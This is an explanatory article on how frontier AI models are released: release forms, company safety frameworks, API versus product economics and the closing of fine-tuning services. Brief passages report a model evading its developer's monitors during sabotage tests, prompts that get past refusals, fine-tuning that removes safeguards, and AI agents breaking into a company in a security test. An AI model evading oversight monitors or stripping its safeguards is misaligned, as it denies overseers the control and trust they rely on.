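# Commercial incentives, government control and competition in the release of powerful AI

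## What does it mean to release an AI model?

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the organisation that built it use it, through a chat window, a paid connection to the organisation's servers, or a file that anyone can download. The decision belongs mostly to developers, the companies and other bodies that train general-purpose AI models. It depends partly on how a developer makes money, since a company that sells access to its models has different reasons to release them than a company that sells only software built on top of them. Competition also matters, because a rival may release first if a developer waits. Governments have begun to claim a say too, most visibly the US government in 2026. People argue most about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability existing at the time. One reason is that a model that can find security flaws for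 a program's maintainers can also find them for attackers.

### Training, fine-tuning and weights

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Training requires a lot of expensive hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trained its model GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days.

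After this stage, a model does little more than continue text. If asked a question, it may respond with more questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen data to change its behaviour, makes it useful. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then often has it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever succeeds. Fine-tuning also teaches models to refuse requests. A model that declines to explain how to make nerve gas usually does so because someone trained it to, and someone else who has the weights can train it not to, at a small fraction of the original cost.

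Running a model also takes chips every time anyone uses it. Transformer quotes an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its computing power to run models, which leaves only about half for training and experiments. Bigger models cost more per answer. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, charged $75 for a million tokens (pieces of words) from its large Claude 3 Opus and $4 for a million from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

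The weights are just a file. Copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run or alter the model without asking permission.

### The forms of release

Between locking that file away and posting it online lie several other arrangements.

| Form | What the user can do | What the developer can observe | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees use the model for research, coding and training other models; outsiders get nothing | Everything, if it keeps logs | Yes |
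| Selective access | Vetted outsiders use the model on agreed terms | Requests and answers, and who sent them | Yes, as long as the weights stay on its servers |
| End product | Anyone uses a finished application, such as a chatbot or coding agent | Requests, answers and what happens inside the application | Yes |
| API access | Customers build their own software on the model | Requests and answers, but not what the customer's software does with them | Yes, though the customer's software stops working |
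| API access with fine-tuning | Customers also change the model's behaviour with their own data | The above, plus the customer's training data | Yes, the altered model included |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone runs, copies and alters the model on their own machines | Almost nothing | No |

A developer can get plenty of use out of a model without releasing it. Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest of a planned family, would come out in 2024, but had not released it by that December. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by Understanding AI, reported that Anthropic had finished the model and was using it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. Bloomberg reported a slipping timetable and disappointing results from large training runs across the industry, so the reason Anthropic had not released the model is disputed. Safety rules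 tend to be lighter for such internal deployment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to show that it has safeguards against misuse by users before it deploys a model externally, but not before it deploys one internally. The company does review high-risk internal uses, but for the danger that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions.

Selective access fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes who gets access rather than what they get. A vetted customer might receive an application, an API account or, in principle, the weights.

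The distinction between an end product and API access matters because a developer writes the model's standing instructions, chooses its tools and sees the whole session in its own application, while an API customer arranges all that for itself. Safeguards can also work differently in the two cases. OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model it released in September 2026, and halts whatever looks unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in the coding agent Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. Several products can also use the same model. In late September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the safety report that comes with a model, to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

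A customer who fine-tunes through an API uploads examples and gets a private version of the model, which stays on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the examples and switch the version off. But the developer's safety tests covered the original model, and further training can weaken or remove its refusals of harmful requests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), enabling fine-tuning on an existing model can therefore trigger a new review of that model, as can publishing its weights.

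A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over the model. If it regrets the decision, it cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded. Google says it guards its weights because a release may let others remove any safeguards that the developer trained into the model or deployed with it. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a study of the risks and benefits, distinguishes this kind of release from a fully open one, in which the developer also publishes the source code, training data and documentation. The difference matters to researchers, but the weights are usually enough for someone who only wants to run the model or strip out its refusals.

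Even a developer that keeps the model's weights private can only partly undo a release. It can close accounts, but it cannot retrieve what the model has already written, such as working attack code or a million answers that a competitor has saved as training data. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply, and anyone with an API account and enough time can try it.

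People began to think of AI release as a matter of degree in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. GPT-2 generated unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce deceptive text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, and it published the largest in November. Because people could download each version, OpenAI could stop releasing larger ones at any point but could not withdraw those it had already published.

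Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers keep the model themselves and give users controlled access to it. It distinguished controls on use (who may use the system, for what, when and how) from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering the system or building a copy without the controls on use. An API can enforce both. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, did not equate closed with safe, because keeping a system closed reduces some risks but concentrates power in the company that holds it.

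### How a company decides

Most large developers now publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which safeguards a model needs before release, given its capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most of the frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk.

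Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to block dangerous exchanges with filters, exempt trusted users, reward outsiders who find a way round the filters, and protect the weights against theft. Anthropic would treat another threshold, for AI research, as crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly explained much of the doubling.

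Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on all its public models and the riskier internal ones, setting out the test results, the safeguards, the remaining danger and whether the benefits justify it. A significantly more capable model released to the public between reports gets a separate analysis. Colleagues criticise the draft, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are informed afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already create. The policy is voluntary, and it usually leaves the final decision to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's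 revenue.

OpenAI describes a similar procedure in more detail. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They send the results to a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards, and the group recommends release, more testing or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model, and may decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

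Astra went through this procedure in four weeks. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, while the decision was still open, the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The headline refers to an earlier break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in an OpenAI security test, which did not involve Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating under the existing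 thresholds and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

The evidence for that judgment was substantial but had gaps. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch those. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's framework expressly makes the chief executive responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

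### Training, release, audience and timing

When journalists write that a company has "held back" a model, they may mean any of four decisions: whether to train it, whether to release it, whom to release it to, and when to release it.

A pause in training need not delay a release. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks and kept a large run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August, while it prepared the existing version for launch. On 30 November 2026, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so nobody can check that the delay happened. That seems right about the dates, since customers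 can see when a model goes on sale but have only the company's word for when it planned to start training.

A model can also be in serious use while the public has no access to it. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before Anthropic released the model publicly. When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave the public the model but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, ahead of a wider programme for defenders.

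Landolt and colleagues complain that the frameworks settle only whether to deploy a model, not how or when. The complaint about how is a little harsh, since OpenAI counts restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard, and Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk trial with a few trusted testers. They have a point about timing. A threshold can delay a launch until the safeguards are ready, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to launch that same week or give defenders another month. Executives make that choice, and they also have to consider what a rival is about to announce and, since 2026, whether government officials want to examine the model first.

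## Why sell finished products instead of models?

A developer that charges for API access has to release a model to earn money from it. A developer that sells a coding agent or an office assistant can use the model inside its product without letting customers build on it directly. In 2025 and 2026, several writers argued that developers would shift towards products, and some thought they might stop selling their best models altogether.

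### Why the price of a model might fall to its cost

Suppose two companies sell an identical product with a marginal cost of $1, meaning each spends $1 to supply one more unit. If both charge $3, either can drop its price to $2.99 and take every customer. The other then drops to $2.98, and the undercutting continues until both charge $1 and make no profit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. It is a paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

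In their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling the use of a model comes unusually close to this textbook case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks. The companies' costs are also similar, because new training methods spread quickly. A railway could be the only line into a town, but a developer can serve customers almost anywhere. Sellers can change their prices at any time, and cheaper models just behind the frontier make it hard for the leaders to collude. Customers can also switch APIs quickly, and some use routing software that switches for them.

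Marginal cost includes the chips and electricity needed to answer a request, but not the training, which a developer has already paid for by the time it sets a price. If the developer charges extra to get that money back, a rival with a similar model can undercut it.

With thin margins, developers would need enormous sales to recover their investment. Narayanan and Kapur start from estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Earning that back over five years would take $0.8–1.6 trillion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5%, which is higher than most airlines achieve, this would require revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

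This is probably too pessimistic. Net profit is what remains after a company subtracts all its costs, including the gradual loss in value of its buildings and chips. A company that writes off its data centres over five years and makes no net profit in that time has still earned back what it paid for them. The answer also depends heavily on the 5% margin, which is the point in dispute. At a margin of 25%, the same calculation gives $3.2–6.4 trillion.

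Narayanan and Kapur also look at six earlier industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecommunications, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital until 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Then capacity caught up and many went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit, and their investors could often have earned more elsewhere. In each case, most of the benefit went to the businesses that used the infrastructure.

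Cloud computing and chip manufacturing turned out to be more profitable. Cloud companies made leaving expensive by charging fees to move data out and offering discounts to customers who committed to spending a certain amount. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC became almost the only company able to make the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that AI developers need either something close to a monopoly, which they think unlikely, or a business that works more like software, where gross margins of 75% are common.

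Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead thinks railways, electricity companies and telecom companies failed to keep more of the value mainly because governments regulated them. If he is right, the historical cases are weaker evidence about the AI industry, whose prices governments mostly don't regulate, and the argument has to rest on Bertrand's model of price competition.

### What happened to prices in 2026

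So far, prices have stayed far above the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, made detailed evidence public on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to partners, Anthropic kept 66 cents.

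The likely reason is a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded what it could supply. A company whose servers are full has no reason to undercut competitors, since it couldn't serve the extra customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to keep margins high. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as companies build more data centres and find more efficient algorithms. High margins in 2026 are consistent with both views, since on either view margins stay high while chips are short.

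There are some signs of price pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Competition from cheap Chinese models may be part of the explanation. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, and part of the savings for customers came from greater efficiency. For example, a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and Anthropic said it had preserved its margins. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but Nolan attributes this largely to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Falling prices alone don't show that a business is becoming a commodity, since costs can fall just as fast.

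### Why customers might stay with a product

Products give developers more ways to keep customers than models do. After a year of use in a company, an assistant has accumulated the company's documents, past conversations and ways of doing things. A competitor's assistant may be just as capable, but someone has to teach it all of that again. Developers can also sign customers up for several years or sell them credits in advance. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for, so that it seems to cost nothing extra.

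People also get attached to particular models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. And it is hard to tell whether one AI's writing or advice is better than another's, even after receiving it. Narayanan and Kapur compare this to hiring a lawyer, where clients who can't judge the work go by reputation and don't necessarily leave for a cheaper lawyer.

Some of these methods have worked poorly so far. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to become an important marketplace, and Anthropic's plugins are too few and too simple to keep customers from switching. Charging for results instead of tokens also creates odd incentives. If a company pays per resolved support ticket, its staff may put several problems into one ticket, while the vendor may close tickets without solving anything.

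In *This is why we can't have nice things*, the newsletter writer benn argues that customers can leave AI applications as easily as they leave models, and that a badly handled price change can quickly send them elsewhere. On this view, developers will have to make leaving difficult on purpose to keep customers.

Anthropic's slowdown gives this some support. Its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the fall mostly to a period when several Claude models disappointed users and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If so, many customers were ready to take new work to whichever company had the better model. But the overall figures don't separate API customers from users of Anthropic's applications, and thezvi also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

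Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because even customers who could easily leave will spend more when they are discovering new uses for AI every month.

### How developers are moving into other businesses

Narayanan and Kapur describe the market as a stack, with models near the bottom. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code come above them, followed by software that works with a company's own records, and finally by agents sold as "digital workers". They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such agent from a major developer. Digital workers are commercially attractive because companies can pay for them from their wage budgets, which are far larger than their software budgets. An agent that has learned how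 every team operates could also become very hard to replace.

Anthropic has moved into design with Claude Design and into general office work with Claude Cowork. With Blackstone and other private investment firms, it has also started Ode with Anthropic, a venture that sends engineers into companies to build custom tools, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*. OpenAI has put its coding agent Codex into ChatGPT. It also offers a version of ChatGPT Work that produces financial models, research notes and presentations for investment banks and equity researchers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

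Customers seem willing to buy both models and products. Among Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, more than half used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. ITHome reports that among business customers who use Claude Code, the top 5% by spending spend about 20 times as much per month as an ordinary business customer who doesn't use it. This is weak evidence of Claude Code's effect on spending, because it compares the biggest spenders in one group with typical customers in the other.

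Established companies have some advantages over a developer that enters these markets. Microsoft has spent decades selling software to businesses and knows how they work. Much of the data that would make an AI assistant valuable is in systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Anthropic also relies on potential competitors to reach its customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The three companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders.

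Smaller software companies have the reverse problem, since their supplier may become their competitor. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls for rules to stop developers from giving such customers worse prices, speed or service to hold them back. Developers can also cut a customer off entirely.

### When a developer might keep its best model

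In July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that the leading companies might have a reason to stop selling their models, depending on how far ahead they are. A developer with a long lead can sell its model at a high markup because customers have no comparable alternative. If several developers are level, models earn little, and the best strategy is to sell good products built on them. A developer with a narrow lead, as Kantrowitz described OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to keep its strongest model for its own products. Competitors then have to build with older technology while the developer signs up their customers.

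A company far ahead of its rivals wouldn't have to sell its most advanced model to earn revenue. It could sell its second-best model, which would still be better than anything they offer, and keep the best one for its own research and products.

When a developer's lead is narrow, the payoff from selling finished products depends on whether customers stay after competitors catch up. A developer with a six-month lead has that long to win customers with a product that nobody else can match. This is worth a lot if those customers find it hard to leave. If benn is right about how easily they leave, the developer has given up six months of API revenue for a fairly small advantage.

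Trading offers another reason to keep a model private. Suppose Bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and a trader can exploit the difference on $100 million of volume a year. The trader makes $1 million. If a second trader learns about it, their combined trading narrows the gap, say to 0.5%, which leaves $500,000 to share, or $250,000 each. The first trader would need at least $750,000 to share the secret, but the second would pay at most $250,000, so they could not agree on a price.

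A developer whose model reads company earnings reports better than any other might earn more by trading with it than by selling access, because every trading firm that bought access would reduce the profit available to the rest. In most work, though, one customer's use doesn't make the model less valuable to another. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters loses nothing when another hospital does the same, and the developer earns more from two paying hospitals than from one. The argument for withholding access therefore applies best to fields like trading, where people profit from knowing what others don't. Even there, a developer could keep one specialised model to itself and go on selling the others.

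A developer that used its model to run its own business would also need to be good at that business. Companies that own shopping centres usually rent out the shops instead of running them, because running a shop takes different skills from building a shopping centre. In trading, for example, a developer with the best model may still lose to an experienced firm with the second-best one. The developer also couldn't use the chips it needs for trading to serve customers or train its next model.

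Developers find some of their own uses of computing worth paying for. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that employees' use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, passed the company's monthly wage bill in April, excluding pay in shares. By September the value of that use had risen more than 250-fold since January. Customers pay well above what it costs Anthropic to run the model, so the comparison exaggerates the expense. It still suggests that AI development is the business in which a developer is most tempted to use its own best model. Concentrating use inside the company also carries risks, because outsiders see less of what the model does.

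### Could every developer stop selling?

In principle, competition could lead to nobody selling models at all. Suppose a developer has to spend $10 million on building an API, writing documentation and setting up a team to catch misuse before it can sell access. If it is the only seller, it earns $100 million, or $90 million after the initial expense. If several developers sell, the price falls to the cost of running the models, and each loses its $10 million. Every developer would most like to be the only seller. If it can't be, it would prefer that nobody sell, because then it loses nothing.

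But if nobody else is selling, any one developer can gain $90 million by starting, so staying out isn't stable when the companies decide only once. Suppose five developers each decide without knowing what the others will do. Selling breaks even when there is a 10% chance that all four rivals stay out, since a 10% chance of $100 million covers the $10 million cost. For that to happen, each developer must stay out with a probability of about 56% (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1). The chance that all five stay out is then only about 6%.

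They could do better without a secret agreement if the situation continues and each threatens to start selling as soon as anybody else does. But rivals would have to carry out the threat quickly. If the $100 million represents a year's income, a sole seller recovers its $10 million in about five weeks and then makes a profit until a rival enters. Carrying out the threat would also cost each rival $10 million to enter a market in which it would then earn nothing.

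Real markets make such restraint even less likely. A company can probably launch a basic service for less than the full cost, and being first has lasting value because customers don't compare every option perfectly. For example, ChatGPT kept its advantage even after Claude had become as good or better. Fear of being copied also rarely stops every company from offering a profitable service, and investors eventually want revenue.

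The number of competitors also matters. Kantrowitz thinks there may be five to seven developers at the frontier, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which care less about making an immediate profit from models. Any one of them could give customers an alternative. A single company that withdraws its API to protect its products faces the same problem, because software companies will buy a rival's model unless the company's own is clearly better.

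### How much money comes from models and products?

*The Model is the Product* (Doria, 2025) quotes a prediction by Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, that developers of closed models would stop selling APIs within two to three years. Doria, who works on model training, saw early signs of this in OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which was available to subscribers but not through an API. Claude 3.7 also worked well in Anthropic's own Claude Code but had problems in Cursor, a competing coding tool built on other companies' models, which suggested that developers could train a model and a product to fit each other.

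Doria also thought that selling tokens no longer made economic sense. Doria estimated that the chips available in 2025 could supply every person on Earth with 10,000 tokens a day, far more than anyone wanted. Then companies started using AI agents, which use tokens quickly, and by 2026 Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand. The essay correctly predicted that developers would build more products, but its explanation has so far been wrong.

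Rao's deadline, as quoted in March 2025, falls between early 2027 and early 2028. Judging by the revenue figures, the leading developers seem unlikely to meet it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss in the same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Largest source of revenue | Businesses that pay by use | ChatGPT |
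| Prospectus | Public since October 2026 | Filed confidentially |

Anthropic told investors that customers who pay by usage would continue to provide "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Most of the rest comes from subscriptions such as Pro and Max, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports. But companies can pay by the token for finished products as well as for API access, so the share that comes from selling models is smaller than Anthropic's phrase suggests, by an unknown amount.

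Other evidence still points to a large API business. Narayanan and Kapur write that the API dominated Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, though they doubted that this would last. In February, Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That was roughly an eighth of Anthropic's total, based on the first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion given in Sacra's *Anthropic*. Sales through the three big cloud companies, where customers buy access to Claude models with their existing accounts, came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months. Ending API sales would be a serious risk for a chief executive in the first year after a stock market listing.

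OpenAI has less to lose, because ChatGPT has long provided most of its revenue. About 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, and its advertising had reached a rate of about $1 billion a year by September 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Реклама в ChatGPT вже приносить OpenAI мільярд доларів у річному вимірі*. OpenAI has yet to publish its prospectus, so the API's share of revenue isn't public. But the company is losing so much money that even a fairly small API business would be hard to give up. It is also still adding to its range for business customers. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

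OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly rejected keeping the best models back. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in July, calling the concentration of power through AI "terrifying". This is a stated intention, and he could change course if OpenAI's finances got worse. In a December memo to staff, reported in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, president Greg Brockman made revenue the company's most important business measure. He promised to keep the free version of ChatGPT, but said that OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for people and companies who could pay before it could offer them to everyone.

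## Who controls training when customers buy products?

A company that has a model's weights, or pays to fine-tune it, can change how the model behaves, while a company that buys a finished product gets the model as its developer trained it. If products are more profitable than models and developers shift towards them, fewer people outside those developers will have a say in how models are trained.

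This only follows if products replace access to models. A developer that launches a coding agent but keeps its fine-tuning service open hasn't taken anything away from its customers. The claim also covers only the later stages of training, because even customers who download the weights had no say over the text the model was first trained on.

### A hospital group's options

A hospital group might want a model to draft discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next.

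The group could download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on thousands of its own letters. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that organisations can do this with private data on machines they control. The group's doctors would choose the examples and decide what the model may do. If the model refused to discuss lethal doses, the poisons unit could train that refusal away. No outside company would see the letters or be able to withdraw the model, so the group could decide when to replace it. But it would have to find the chips and the engineers itself.

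The group could instead pay a developer to do the training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, explains that the customer supplies the examples, so the doctors would still decide what a good letter looks like. The developer would set the rules on acceptable use and could see both the examples and the letters. If the group later changed supplier, it could keep its examples but would have to train a new model.

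With plain API access, the group can't train the model. It sends its own instructions and the patient's records with each request. The instructions can control format and tone quite well. They can also add to the developer's restrictions but aren't supposed to remove them. The developer sees the requests, within the contract's limits.

Since the group has no trained model to lose at this point, it can probably change supplier easily if its tool writes one letter at a time. Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* argues that switching is harder for an agent that works through a long task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning and give customers only an encrypted version. A customer can send this back to the same company to continue a task, but can't read it or pass it to another company's model. Losing that reasoning can seriously hurt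 performance. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between steps and compress older material, the model's score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Mozilla.ai has an interest in the problem because it is building software that would make customers less dependent on one supplier, but the scores come from OpenAI.

Finally, the group could buy a finished letter-writing assistant. The seller picks the model, writes its standing instructions and decides when to change either. The hospital would usually have to replace the whole product to change the model. Tunguz, an investor, calls this arrangement take-it-or-leave-it and cites Salesforce, which made Claude the default model in its sales software and in Slack. The seller may also see how doctors correct each draft, and those corrections would make excellent training data. A contract can rule out that use. For example,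 in August 2026, ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* page listed OpenAI's business plan as excluding training on customers' data by default.

People who buy products still influence training indirectly, by complaining or cancelling. Users got GPT-4o back without having access to its weights, but they could only ask OpenAI to restore a model it had already made, and OpenAI could have refused.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

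OpenAI opened its self-service fine-tuning in August 2023. In 2024, it reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. A year later, OpenAI was still telling businesses that an ordinary GPT model was like a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one like a tailored suit.

It began closing the service in 2026. From 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to train new models.

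Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. A hospital that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in early January 2027 could use the result for less than two weeks, unless it arranged dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to customers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, so writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than training, and fewer customers need to train. The consultant Rinat Abdullin largely agrees, and thinks fine-tuning works but costs too much, takes too long and carries too much risk compared with the alternatives. A customer on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *OpenAI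 is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected that the company had no chips to spare. Both explanations could be right, since a company short of chips has good reason to drop a service that customers are using less.

Neither explanation involves keeping control of training, but customers still lose that control. A hospital that only wants tidier letters may not notice, though better prompts can't replace fine-tuning for a customer that needs to change what the model refuses to do. Other developers hadn't followed OpenAI when Sawers wrote in May. Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon still offered it for Claude.

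### Companies that still train

Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, has bet that customers do want to train models. In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the company argues that having to hire engineers, find chips and repair failed training runs kept most businesses from customising models. Its service, Tinker, manages the machines and leaves the training decisions to the customer. Thinking Machines and OpenAI are each defending their own business decisions, and neither has published figures on how many customers would train a model if it were easy.

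Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes how customers train models through Tinker. Redwood, which researches AI safety, got early access in return for reporting bugs. Tinker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, that changes the model's output. The customer sends in text and a formula for scoring what the model does with it. Tinker's servers calculate which changes to the LoRA would improve the score, and the customer tells them when to apply the changes. OpenAI accepted customers' data but trained on it with its own method, whereas Tinker's customers can write the method too. Because each customer changes only a LoRA on the same model, the servers can handle many customers' jobs together, which saves a lot of computing power.

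Customers can download the LoRA. If the base model is open-weight, they can then run the two together elsewhere. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Tinker has offered since December 2025, is one such model. This gives customers almost as much freedom as the hospital with its own copy of the weights, without having to buy chips for training.

Thinking Machines shows that a company can build a business on letting outsiders train models, at least models behind the frontier. It released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it planned to earn its revenue from Tinker instead of charging for access to Inkling. The hedge fund Bridgewater pays for Tinker to improve models' work on financial tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Willison, a software blogger, noted that Thinking Machines itself said Inkling was not the strongest model available. Customers who want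 that much control over training generally have to accept a weaker model.

Thinking Machines released its next model, Inkling 2 Small, in November, at first only through Tinker, where customers could train it but not download its weights. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

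A few product companies also train their own models. According to Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI, the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin are training more than ever, with their own specialists and chips, and keep improving their models through use in their products. Voss said nearly everyone else has stopped training and works on prompts, tools and tests instead. Coding tools suit this kind of training because they can record whether a programmer kept a suggestion and whether the code ran.

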